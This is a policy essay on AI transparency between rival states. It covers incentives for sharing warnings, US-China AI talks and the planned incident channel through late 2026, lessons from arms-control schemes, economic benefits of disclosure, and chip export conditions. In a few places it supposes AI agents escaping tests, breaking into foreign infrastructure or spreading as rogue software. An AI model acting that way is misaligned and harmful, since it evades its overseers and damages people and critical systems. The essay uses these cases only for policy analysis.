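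Suppose states A and B each have a new piece of information for the other every month. The sender loses 2 by sharing it and the receiver gains 3, so each state gains 1 from a swap. A state that takes the other's information and withholds its own gains 3 that month, but the other then stops sharing. If they have only one chance to swap, both withhold, because neither has future exchanges to lose.

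If they expect to keep swapping, each has something to lose. Say there is a 90% chance each month that relations stay good enough for the exchange to continue. The table shows what happens if they save up their information and swap it less often. (The numbers are invented.)

| How often they swap | Saved by withholding once | Average value of all future swaps | Does the exchange last? |
|---|---|---|---|
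| Every month | 2 | 9 | Yes |
| Every three months | 6 | 8.1 | Yes |
| Every year | 24 | 4.7 | No |

In general, the exchange can last if δ^n ≥ c/b, where δ is the chance that it continues each month, n is the number of months between swaps, c is what a state loses by sharing and b is what it gains by receiving. Here 0.9^n must be at least 2/3, so the two states can wait three months between swaps but not four.

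Reciprocity can sustain exchanges of warnings and notifications between rival governments, as each side keeps sharing because the other will stop if it doesn't. Schelling argued similarly in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that adversaries who cannot trust each other with one large settlement may manage a series of small ones, since cheating on any of them would forfeit the rest.

The example assumes that neither side knows which swap will be the last, because if they knew, both would withhold on that occasion. It also assumes that B notices when A withholds, which is often false for AI because B may not know that A had anything to share. A fixed schedule helps, because if both sides have promised test results on a named model by the first of March, B will notice if A's do not arrive.

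### Why a warning is easier to share than a capability

State A can benefit from warning state B about an accident even if B never does the same for A. Suppose one of A's AI agents escapes from a test and breaks into B's electricity company. B may think that A has attacked it. If retaliation would do A 100 units of harm, and a warning cuts the chance of it from 10% to 2%, the warning reduces A's expected harm by 8 units. A usually gets no such benefit from revealing a capability.

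A warning also gives away less. It describes how one system failed, which may not be A's best, and it loses most of its value to a rival once somebody fixes the problem. B is also more likely to discover that A has stayed silent, since B's engineers may find the agent in the network. A warning can still suggest that A is ahead, as in Ding's model of rival laboratories, so A might describe what the agent did and leave out what else it can do.

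In June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, and American aircraft took off to help it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline between Washington and Moscow to tell Soviet leaders where the planes were going, so that they would not think the United States was joining Israel's war. Soviet ships were following the American fleet, so Moscow had its own way to check his message.

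Government B will find a warning about AI harder to believe, because an attacker can also phone and claim that its attack is an accident. Suppose B initially thinks there is a 70% chance that a break-in was an accident. Government A always warns B of accidents it notices in time, but if A is attacking, it sends a false warning half the time.

| B's estimate of the chance of an accident | If A notices every accident in time | If A notices 60% of them in time |
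|---|---|---|
| After a warning | 82% | 74% |
| After silence | 0% | 65% |

If government A notices every accident, government B can treat A's silence as proof of an attack. In practice that rule would be dangerous, because A may not notice an accident when it happens. Anthropic, for example, found its three incidents of 2026 only by going back through old records. A hotline could make such an accident more dangerous if B expected a call and A didn't know it had anything to report.

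Warnings are more persuasive when they include evidence B can check, such as the internet addresses the agent used and a log of its actions. If only one attacker in ten could supply a convincing log, a warning with a log would raise B's estimate in the second column to 93% instead of 74%.

### What AI confidence-building measures would carry

Hotlines and notifications are examples of confidence-building measures. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) describes such measures as voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and help them communicate. They do not limit what either side builds.

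Horowitz and Scharre (2021) adapted several such measures from the Cold War for military AI in *AI and International Stability*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes a workshop that OpenAI and a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, held in January 2023 on foundation models, which are large AI models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The last column of the table is a judgement that comes from neither document.

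| Measure | What B would learn about A | Could B check it? |
|---|---|---|
| **From the 2021 report** | | |
| Rules for encounters between autonomous ships or aircraft, modelled on a 1972 naval agreement | How A's machines will behave near B's | Yes, at each encounter |
| Marks on autonomous vehicles | That no human is steering | Partly, since A can leave the marks off |
| Areas closed to autonomous weapons | Where A's machines will not go | Partly, with patrols and satellites |
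| Openness about how armies test AI | Which tests A requires | Only that the rules exist |
| Human control of nuclear launches | How A would decide to launch | No |
| **From the 2023 workshop** | | |
| Hotlines | A's explanation of an event | Only if evidence comes with it |
| Sharing of incidents | What failed, and how | Often, if B uses similar systems |
| System cards | What the developer found in its tests | Only if B can get the model |
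| Watermarks and records of origin | Whether AI made a picture or message | Yes, if the mark survives |
| Joint searches for a model's weaknesses, and simulated crises | How A's experts work and react | Yes, because B takes part |
| Shared data and tests | How A measures danger | Yes, by running the tests |

Most of the 2023 measures depend on companies, because companies own the models and keep the records. Governments can share over a hotline only what companies have told them.

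Two more recent proposals focus on the United States and China. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* suggests a dedicated line for urgent cases, such as an autonomous system that malfunctions, criminals who steal a frontier model's weights, or a hijacked AI system that attacks infrastructure in several countries. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), would add less urgent work, in which the two sides would agree on definitions, routinely exchange information about risks and rules, write procedures for notifying each other, and review incidents afterwards. IAPS observes that dialogues between the two countries have lasted when they were regular, narrow and useful to both, which fits the example of monthly swaps.

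### The American and Chinese record

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and a department of the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese side, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the talks partly as a way to steady the wider relationship, as climate talks had once done, while the United States saw them as specialised work on AI safety. The two sides issued no joint statement, and there is no public sign that they exchanged technical information.

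In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed, in the words of the White House account, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In mid-2026 Asia Society still called this the only concrete understanding about AI between the two countries.

The Lima statement is narrower than a 2022 promise by the United States, Britain and France to keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear weapons. It covers only the decision itself, so either party to it could honour it while using an AI system to sort radar data and identify incoming missiles for the president.

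The Geneva channel ended with the change of American president in January 2025. Asia Society attributes this mainly to how the United States had staffed it. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without official talks. Unofficial talks continued. In November 2025, more than 30 people from the two countries met in Dubai and discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers and what each side meant by "loss of control" (CISS, *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security*, 2025).

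When President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should talk about AI. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed this a few days later, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), but few details followed.

On September 20 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, and spoke of moving "from opaque to more transparency". The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), describes a meeting about trade and has only one sentence saying that the teams also discussed AI. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system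 to China*.

Xi then paid a state visit to Washington. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that it ended without a formal AI agreement, but each government published a list of what the two had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both lists, which differ slightly:

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
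| Their status | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agree to establish them |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel for incidents | Agreed to establish one | Agree to establish one |

"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. Neither list defines an incident or sets out what a warning should contain. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese version in full, with AI seventh of the eight items. According to the same document, the two armed forces will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

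In a November 10 speech, Bessent said the United States and China expected to compare how they review advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). If they do, it would be the most substantial exchange so far.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day Bessent announced on television that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions.

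It is unclear what this promise covers. Bessent first applied it to "any military decisions" and then to "major" actions and operations, according to remarks quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Ship defences that automatically shoot down incoming missiles would break the broad version but probably not the narrow one. The agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

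### Is the incident channel open?

By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the U.S.-China warning channel was working. Neither government had announced that it was, or reported sending a warning through it. On November 10 Bessent still described the channel as a plan. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. It is also unclear whether the AI exchange due in November took place separately from the leaders' meeting.

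The US and Chinese governments may have made more progress in private, since they would have reasons not to publish a list of contacts. Officials can also pass on a warning through an embassy, but this may be too slow when an AI agent can cross a border in seconds, and embassy staff may not know what model weights are. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at a summit in Miami.

### What the talks are worth

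Some former American officials think the talks are useful even if they produce no agreement. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. Chu argued in July 2026 that talking is how the United States learns where China is going with AI and what has worked or failed. She also asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them.

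Chinese officials can read that argument too, which gives them a reason to say less. It also applies in reverse, since they would learn about American AI at the same meetings. The United States probably learns more about a Chinese model's capabilities by downloading it than by asking a diplomat. Talks are better for learning what no test measures, such as which accidents worry Chinese officials and which ministry would handle one.

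Sceptics doubt that anyone would use the channel when it mattered. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary, even though the two countries had a working line.

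Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, thinks a notification system would be easy to set up but would do little to reduce competition, and notes that it leaves out the companies. Trust between the United States and China is low. On September 8, three American agencies accused six Chinese firms of copying American models by training on their output. China called the accusation groundless.

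Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing replies that an alert system requires only that both countries admit they are vulnerable to the same things, not that they trust each other. This is convincing for accidents that would hurt both, such as a rogue agent spreading through software that American and Chinese companies share. It is less convincing for an accident at a military laboratory, where a warning would reveal that the laboratory was working on such agents. The sceptics' case is a better reason to expect little from the channel than to oppose it, because the channel would cost very little.

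### Declarations with many signatures

The United States has also tried to get a wider group of states to agree on common principles. In February 2023 it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and that November it issued a revised version, which left out the original's call for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. States that endorse the declaration promise to check that their military AI complies with international law, to have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, to test systems throughout their life cycles, and to be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

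A series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) has run alongside the declaration and, later, discussions at the United Nations. At the first, in The Hague in 2023, about 60 states endorsed a call to action, including the United States and China. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 endorsed a more detailed blueprint, including the United States but not China. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present signed the summit's declaration, mentioned earlier, which the United States, China, Russia and Israel all refused.

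In A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, because governments wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while adversaries remained free. Reciprocal promises between two rivals would address that worry better than a declaration that the strongest military powers can ignore.

### How older schemes fared

Other fields have decades of experience with exchanges of this kind.

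| Scheme | What states share | Participation | What others can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention declarations, since 1987 | High-security laboratories, biodefence work and unusual outbreaks | Under half of members in most years before the 2020s, and roughly 100 of about 185 since | Almost nothing, unless a member invites visitors |
| Vienna Document, since 1990 | Details of armed forces, and 42 days' notice of exercises with 9,000 or more troops | More than 50 states, though Russia stopped sharing information in 2023 | A good deal, since each state must accept up to three inspections a year |
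| Open Skies Treaty, in force since 2002 | Photographs from agreed flights over one another's territory | More than 1,500 flights by 2020, and 34 members at its height | The photographs themselves |

The declarations made under the Biological Weapons Convention are the closest match to an exchange of AI safety reports. Members promise to file every year, but nobody penalises those that don't, and the convention has no inspectors to check what they file. A state with something to hide can therefore file as easily as any other, as the Soviet Union did in the late 1980s while it was running the largest biological weapons programme in history. Declarations from honest members still help others see where to direct questions.

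The Vienna Document requires members to invite observers to exercises with 13,000 or more troops, but a state can avoid this by reporting a lower number. In 2017 Russia announced that its Zapad exercise with Belarus would involve 12,700 troops, while Western governments put the number several times higher. An AI scheme that required notice of training runs above a certain size would give developers the same reason to report a size just below the threshold, or to split one run into two.

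Even so, the Vienna Document produced useful information just before it failed. In February 2022 Ukraine used it to ask Russia to explain the troops near the border. Russia had 48 hours to reply and did not. Its silence was more informative because it had agreed to answer such requests. Russia invaded less than two weeks later. The American and Chinese channel would benefit from a similar rule, under which either side could ask about a suspicious event and expect an answer within a fixed time. An honest "we don't know yet" would have to count as an answer.

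Open Skies provided the most reliable information of the three. Officials from the observed country flew on the plane, and both sides received the same pictures, so neither could easily fake them. Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad and near its border with Georgia, and the United States responded by restricting Russian flights over Hawaii. Both countries still left the treaty, the United States in 2020 and Russia in 2021. Reciprocity had sustained the exchange for nearly two decades, but it also led each side to answer restrictions with its own, which helped to end the treaty. The United States also had satellites that could capture much of what the flights did, so it had less to lose by leaving.

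### Which AI exchanges contain anything checkable

Compared with those three schemes, exchanges between the United States and China on AI have so far included almost nothing that the other side could check.

| Exchange | What the other side can check |
|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Nothing that either side has made public |
| Lima statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Nothing, without access to the other's command systems |
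| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Whether meetings happen and whether anyone answers |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI, November 2026 | Nothing, and it has no published wording |
| Political Declaration and REAIM texts | Whether a state has published the policies it promised, but not whether its army follows them |
| Planned comparison of how each side reviews models | Possibly a good deal, depending on what they bring |

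Most of these exchanges are cheap talk, as defined earlier. The nuclear statement is nearly an exception, because breaking a president's promise would somewhat damage a government's reputation, but only if someone found out.

Unverified statements can be useful when both governments want the same thing. Neither gains by lying about which official answers the phone at night or what it means by "loss of control". Agreements on such matters need no verification, and they are most of what a hotline requires before it is first used. Unverified statements are unreliable when one side would gain from being wrongly believed, as with a promise to keep humans in charge of weapons.

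The planned comparison of reviews would be of little use if officials only described their procedures, because neither side could tell whether its rival follows them. It would be more useful if testers in both countries ran the same questions on GLM-5.3, which both can download, and compared scores. Neither country would reveal anything about its secret models, and a large difference in scores would show that their tests measure different things. The next month they could do the same with an American open-weight model.

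## How opacity about AI could deter trade and investment

Rival governments are not the only outsiders who care how a state uses AI. Banks lend to it, exporters ship goods through its ports and companies build factories on its soil, and all of them can take their money elsewhere. A government may therefore have an economic reason to be open about its AI, even if openness does nothing for peace. The argument has four premises:

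1. Traders and investors depend on how a foreign government will act.
2. When a government uses AI in its administration, regulation or defence, outsiders find its actions harder to predict.
3. Traders and investors charge for this unpredictability, or stay away.
4. Credible disclosure lowers the charge by more than the disclosure costs.

The first premise needs little defence, since a government can tax a factory, close it or start a war nearby. The other three are less certain. Economists have tested versions of the third and fourth on other kinds of uncertainty, such as unpublished economic data and threatened tariffs. None of the studies described below is about AI, so they support the argument only by analogy.

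### What a reliable state pays when lenders can't recognise it

Suppose two smaller states each want to borrow for a year, and both use AI to collect taxes. In one the system works well, and the state will repay with probability 0.99. In the other it is prone to failures that could leave the treasury short, and the probability is 0.90. Lenders need an expected return of 3% and recover nothing if a state defaults, so they set the interest rate r to satisfy p(1 + r) = 1.03, where p is the chance of repayment. (The numbers are invented.)

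| What lenders believe | Chance of repayment | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| The state is reliable | 0.99 | 4.0% |
| The state is unreliable | 0.90 | 14.4% |
| It is equally likely to be either | 0.945 | 9.0% |

If lenders cannot tell the reliable state from the unreliable one, both pay 9.0%. The reliable state would save nearly 5 percentage points by proving that it is reliable. The unreliable state would then pay over 5 points more, so it prefers to keep lenders uncertain. So far, disclosure only moves money from one borrower to the other. After allowing for defaults, one state's gain exactly equals the other's loss, and lenders expect a 3% return either way.

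Transparency does more good when opacity would have prevented a loan. Suppose the reliable state wants to borrow for a port that would earn 7%. The port is worth building at an interest rate of 4.0% but not at 9.0%, so at the higher rate the state gives up on it. Lenders then realise that only the unreliable state still wants to borrow, and charge it 14.4%.

Economists call this the lemons problem, after American slang for a bad used car. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, imagined cars whose quality ranges evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times as much, so every car should be sold. But buyers cannot see the quality. At a price of 1, only owners of cars worth 1 or less will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, which is less than the price. The average car is also worth less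 than the price at any other price, so nobody buys one.

The market fails because sellers know more than buyers. In Akerlof's example, trade continues if both sides are equally unsure about each car. Likewise, if neither state in the loan example had tested its tax system, 9.0% would be a fair rate for both and neither would have anything to prove. A government that runs tests and keeps the results to itself can create a lemons problem.

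The saving also depends on how much damage the AI could do. If a faulty tax system lowered the chance of repayment only to 0.98, the reliable state would save about half a point instead of five.

### Does AI make a government harder to predict?

AI could make some governments more predictable. A customs officer may be tired or want a bribe. Software can apply the same rule to every container, although it can also repeat a mistake each time.

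Suppose officers wrongly hold 2% of shipments, more or less at random, and an AI system wrongly holds only 1%. But the system's mistakes depend on the product, so it holds everything that one exporter in a hundred sends. A company that ships 100 containers of a single product would lose about two to the officers. With the AI system, it would have a 99% chance of losing none and a 1% chance of losing all 100. An investor with shares in a hundred exporters should prefer the AI system, but a small exporter that could not survive losing everything might prefer the officers.

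A government can also replace its AI overnight, so an exporter may learn little about this year's system from its experience with last year's. A company waiting for a building permit or a drug licence could face the same problem when regulators use AI. When a state uses AI in defence, investors mainly worry about war, which hidden AI capabilities can make more likely, as in the earlier bargaining examples.

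But investors can only charge for a risk they know about. If State C installs AI in its customs service without announcing it and nothing goes wrong, foreign companies may never notice. Announcing the system, even with good test results, could make them worry for the first time. The second premise is therefore plausible for some uses of AI and doubtful for others, and a government might gain little by disclosing a use that nobody had thought about.

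### A tariff threat that never came true

The best evidence that traders respond to unpredictable governments comes from China's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001. The United States had charged China its ordinary low tariffs since 1980, but only temporarily. After the Tiananmen Square protests, Congress voted every year in the 1990s on whether to revoke them, and the House of Representatives voted to do so three times. China never lost the low tariffs, but if it had, the average tariff on its goods in 2000 would have jumped from 4% to 31%. When China joined the WTO, the United States made the low tariffs permanent.

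Handley and Limão (2017), in *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare*, compared thousands of products and found that Chinese exports to the United States grew faster in industries where the threatened tariff increase had been larger, but only where exporters had up-front costs they could not recover. The same measure of the threat did not predict China's exports to other large industrial countries, so a general improvement in Chinese industry is an unlikely explanation. Using a model fitted to these data, they estimate that the end of the threat accounts for over a third of the growth in China's exports to the United States between 2000 and 2005.

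Handley and Limão attribute 71% of the effect to risk alone, meaning that exports would have risen 71% as much even if the United States had fixed its tariffs at the higher average level that exporters expected in the long run.

A company considering a factory in State C could behave in the same way. The factory costs 100, which the company cannot get back. There is an 80% chance that C's new AI regulator will treat the company sensibly, making the factory worth 150, and a 20% chance that it won't, making the factory worth 20. The factory is worth 124 on average, so building now yields an expected profit of 24. If the company waits a year to see how the regulator behaves, it can build only if the regulator proves sensible. Waiting yields an expected profit of 40, or 36 if the delay costs a tenth of the profit, so the company waits. If the factory were certain to be worth 124, the company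 would build at once. C loses a year of investment because the outcome is uncertain, even though the average outcome is good.

Other economists dispute the role of the WTO. Alessandria, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Trade Policy Dynamics*, examine China's exports to the United States from 1950 to 2008 and conclude that the risk of losing the low tariffs fell substantially between 1986 and 1992 and changed little afterwards. They find that exports were still responding to the 1980 tariff cut after China joined the WTO. If they are right, the growth that Handley and Limão attribute to the end of the threat in 2001 had started long before.

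The case also supports disclosure less strongly than it first appears to. American policy was already transparent, since Congress debated and voted in public and anyone could look up both sets of tariffs. It was still unpredictable because exporters had no promise that would hold from one year to the next. By analogy, State C might reassure investors more by binding itself to give six months' notice before changing its customs AI than by publishing the current version's test scores.

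Handley and Limão's estimates also suggest that an unpredictable government harms its own citizens. They estimate that ending the threat helped American consumers as much as a permanent tariff cut of 13 percentage points on Chinese goods would have. But they also estimate that ending it lowered American manufacturing sales and employment by more than 1%, so a government may face pressure at home to stay unpredictable.

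### When a public warning drives money away

Investors can also avoid a country altogether. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an international body that sets standards against money laundering, publishes a "grey list" of countries that have weak controls but have agreed to improve them. The list does not forbid business with these countries.

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) covers emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017. Its main estimate is that foreign capital inflows fell by 7.6% of quarterly GDP when a country was grey-listed. Kida and Paetzold used machine learning to choose which of 2,842 possible influences on capital flows to control for. Using only the quarters closest to the listing reduced the estimate to 4.8%. Grey-listings made up only 0.7% of the observations, and several earlier studies had found little or no effect.

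FATF lists countries because their controls are weak, and weak controls alone might drive investors away. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, tried to isolate the effect of the formal listing and estimated that it reduced inflows by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. Their figure is smaller partly because it leaves out how investors reacted while FATF was still evaluating the country. When a country left the list, only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows came back, perhaps because banks end relationships faster than they rebuild them.

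An international list of states with poorly controlled AI might have a similar effect, but only if banks and insurers had a reason to act on it. Many banks avoid grey-listed countries because checking each customer there costs too much, even when they don't suspect the customer of a crime. Banks have no comparable obligation to check how a government uses AI.

The grey list also complicates the case for governments volunteering information. The listed countries had weak controls before FATF listed them, but much of the foreign money left only around the time of the announcement. Some local investors seem to have known about the problems sooner, since Kida and Paetzold found that money flowing out of these countries surged a few quarters earlier. Until the listing, opacity had benefited the governments with the weakest controls, as it did the unreliable borrower in the loan example.

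### Does publishing information lower borrowing costs?

The closest test of the fourth premise comes from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which writes a report assessing each member's economy, usually once a year. It kept these reports confidential until 1999, when it began letting governments publish them. It also invited governments to meet a standard for releasing economic data on time, and to publish expert reports on how well their institutions, such as bank supervisors, met international standards.

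In *Does Transparency Pay?*, Glennerster and Shin (2008) followed 23 emerging economies from 1999 to mid-2002 and found that when countries adopted transparency reforms, their spreads (the extra interest they pay compared with the US government) fell by 11% on average. A typical country in the sample, with a spread of 5 percentage points and foreign debt worth half its GDP, would have saved about 0.28% of GDP a year.

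The obvious objection is reverse causation, since governments with good news are more likely to publish and good news itself lowers borrowing costs. Glennerster and Shin addressed this using the IMF's timetable. Most countries had a review every 12 months, so the date of a government's last confidential review largely determined when it could first publish. Colombia could first publish in December 1999 and Poland in March 2000, for reasons unrelated to how their economies were doing that month. Glennerster and Shin then predicted which governments would publish from facts that the latest news could not affect, such as income and the rule of law in the late 1990s.

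This method gave an estimated fall of about 50%, but the estimate was much less precise, and they had no convincing explanation for why it was larger. The 11% is their cautious figure. It comes from a simpler method that compares each country with itself over time but does not remove the good-news bias. When they repeated the analysis 1,000 times with random reform dates, just under 9% of the runs produced a result at least as strong as the real one.

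Moretti (2012), in *Transparency and Emerging Market Bond Spreads*, challenged the result. A country's spread this month is usually close to its spread last month, so a few years of data contain less independent information than they seem to. Glennerster and Shin had adjusted for this, but Moretti applied a different correction to data from 18 countries and got different results. The last column of the table is a judgement about what each reform would look like for AI.

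| Reform | Glennerster and Shin | Moretti | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the IMF's regular assessment | Lower spreads | Negligible effect | Letting outside testers publish what they find |
| Releasing economic data to a set standard | Lower spreads | Not tested | Publishing accident figures on fixed dates |
| Publishing expert reports on institutions | Weaker evidence of lower spreads | Spreads lower by nearly 0.3 points, 1999–2007 | Publishing audits of AI safeguards |

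Both studies found that some form of openness lowered borrowing costs, but they differ on which form. Later work favours the data standards. *The Effects of Data Transparency Policy Reforms* (Choi and Hashimoto, 2017) found that spreads were 15% lower a year after countries joined the standards. *Improving Sovereign Financing Conditions Through Data Transparency* (Gonzalez-Garcia, 2022) found that spreads also fell, most of all in countries with weaker governance. The IMF runs the standards and published both these papers, as well as Glennerster and Shin's.

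Broader comparisons support the same conclusion. Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland (2014), in *Measuring Transparency*, built an index for 125 countries from the economic data that governments reported to the World Bank between 1980 and 2010, treating missing data as a sign of opacity. In a later book, *Information, Democracy, and Autocracy*, they report that more transparent countries attract more investment. Reverse causation is harder to rule out here, since a growing economy attracts investors and also gives a government better figures to report and more money to collect them. The index also records whether data exist, not how good they are, as *Do the Bretton Woods Institutions Promote Economic Transparency?* notes. An index that counted governments' AI safety reports would have the same flaw, because it would give an uninformative report as much weight as a candid one.

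The IMF's scheme did spread. By mid-2002, 12 of the 23 countries had published an assessment, and by February 2007 so had 90% of all IMF members. One likely reason is that withholding information was expensive. Glennerster and Shin found that spreads rose by 10% to 16% when a government released only a short summary of a report that investors knew the IMF had written. No outside body writes a regular report on each government's AI, so withholding information about AI would probably cost a government less.

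Governments could test directly whether the economic argument applies to AI by copying the timetable. For example, 20 smaller states could agree to let auditors assess the AI in their customs and tax offices, in an order drawn by lot, and to publish the results. If a state's borrowing spread usually fell soon after its own turn, but not after its neighbours' turns, good news would be an unlikely explanation.

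### Would the saving cover the cost?

A state with $50 billion of foreign debt would eventually save $275 million a year if its spread fell by 0.55 percentage points, as in Glennerster and Shin's typical case. The saving would grow to that level as the state replaced old loans with new ones. AI is only one of many things that affect whether a state repays its debts, so AI disclosure would probably have a much smaller effect. Still, a fall of 0.01 percentage points would save $5 million a year, which might pay for audits of a few civilian systems.

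Openness may have bigger drawbacks than the audits. Glennerster and Shin suggest that some governments stayed opaque because openness would have limited their freedom to change policy. With AI, governments also have to protect secrets, since rivals can read anything they publish for investors. But most investors would probably learn more from how a state's customs, tax and licensing systems work than from its military AI, so the economic argument is much stronger for disclosing civilian uses than for opening military data centres.

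A state can also reassure traders and investors without revealing how its AI works. Akerlof mentions guarantees, brand names and licences as ways sellers can overcome the lemons problem. State C could guarantee to pay an exporter $10,000 whenever its customs AI wrongly holds a shipment. The guarantee would cost C an average of $10 per shipment if the system made that mistake once in 1,000 shipments, but $500 if it did so once in 20, so a state that knew its system was bad would be reluctant to offer it. However, the exporter would need a court that could make C pay, and a government can often influence its own courts.

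### Investors may care more about growth

China had adopted none of the three IMF reforms by mid-2002. Yet Handley and Limão report that the share of the world's imports that came from China rose from 2% in 1990 to 11% in 2010. Foreign companies bought from a fast-growing economy without first insisting on openness. If AI makes a country much more productive, investors may put up with a secretive government there too.

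Shareholders are especially likely to invest in an opaque state despite the risk, because they share in a country's growth. Suppose an open state offers a profit of 6% with a 1% chance of losing everything, and an opaque state with better AI offers 20% with a 10% chance of losing everything. The expected return is about 5% in the open state and 8% in the opaque one, so an investor who can spread the risk would choose the opaque state. A lender earns the same interest however fast the economy grows, so they have more reason to care about the 10% chance of loss. Most of the evidence that openness is financially beneficial comes from government bonds, and it may not apply to companies choosing where to build a data centre.

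Large states also have less to gain from openness, because investors study them anyway. Glennerster and Shin estimate that meeting the IMF's data standard would cut the spread by a third for Venezuela, which had about average debt for the sample, but by almost nothing for Brazil and Argentina, which had the most. If the same is true of AI, the United States and China would save little by disclosing more to investors, while a smaller state that few analysts follow could save much more.

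Investors who care mostly about growth may still want governments to disclose some information about AI capabilities rather than safeguards. A government that wants their money would then have a reason to advertise what its country's AI can do and say little about how often it fails.

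## Disclosure as a condition for buying chips and selling AI

The American government asks foreign companies what they do with AI chips, and it can block a sale if it objects to the answer.

Suppose a company in State C wants to buy chips from State A. A fears diversion, meaning that the company will pass the chips to State B or rent them to B's companies over the internet. The sale is worth 10 to A, diversion would do A 100 worth of harm, and A puts the chance of it at 20%. The expected harm is 20, so A refuses. If the company hands over its customer list and lets A's officials count the chips, and this cuts the chance to 5%, A sells. (The numbers are invented.)

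C can also get the chips by being a useful ally. In general, A sells if v + g > pH, where v is the value of the sale, g is the value of C's goodwill, p is the chance of diversion and H is the harm diversion would do. If A needs C's help in a war and values that help at 15, it will sell without checks, because 10 + 15 is more than the expected harm of 20. But if A distrusts C so much that checks only lower the chance of diversion from 60% to 30%, and C has no goodwill to offer, even complete openness won't get it the chips.

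A foreign company selling AI faces the reverse problem, because its customers fear spying or hidden controls. Most of the cases below involve AI itself, but there are few of them, and the governments usually had several motives.

### What the United States asks of chip buyers

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and extended the controls to many other countries in 2023. In October 2024 it offered data centres in those other countries a way to get chips without a licence for each shipment. The terms, set out in the Federal Register (2024), were the most detailed exchange of disclosure for access so far. An applicant had to list its current and potential customers, describe who could enter the building or log on to the computers, and explain how much computing power each use needed. The US government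 would also consider whether the host government had given assurances about security. An approved company then had to report twice a year on its chips, their uses and its customers, and let American officials inspect the site. BIS said the company would get easier and more predictable access to what it needed "in return".

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have sorted all countries into tiers, with the lightest terms for buyers in a short list of allied countries, including Japan, Germany and Britain. Estonia and Poland were not in the top tier, although both belong to NATO. For some purchases, buyers in the top tier would have had to certify that they would not transfer the chips outside those countries, even by renting them out remotely, according to JD Supra. Companies from the United States and certain allied countries could have received a single authorisation to build data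 centres around the world, while others would have needed approval for specified locations, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

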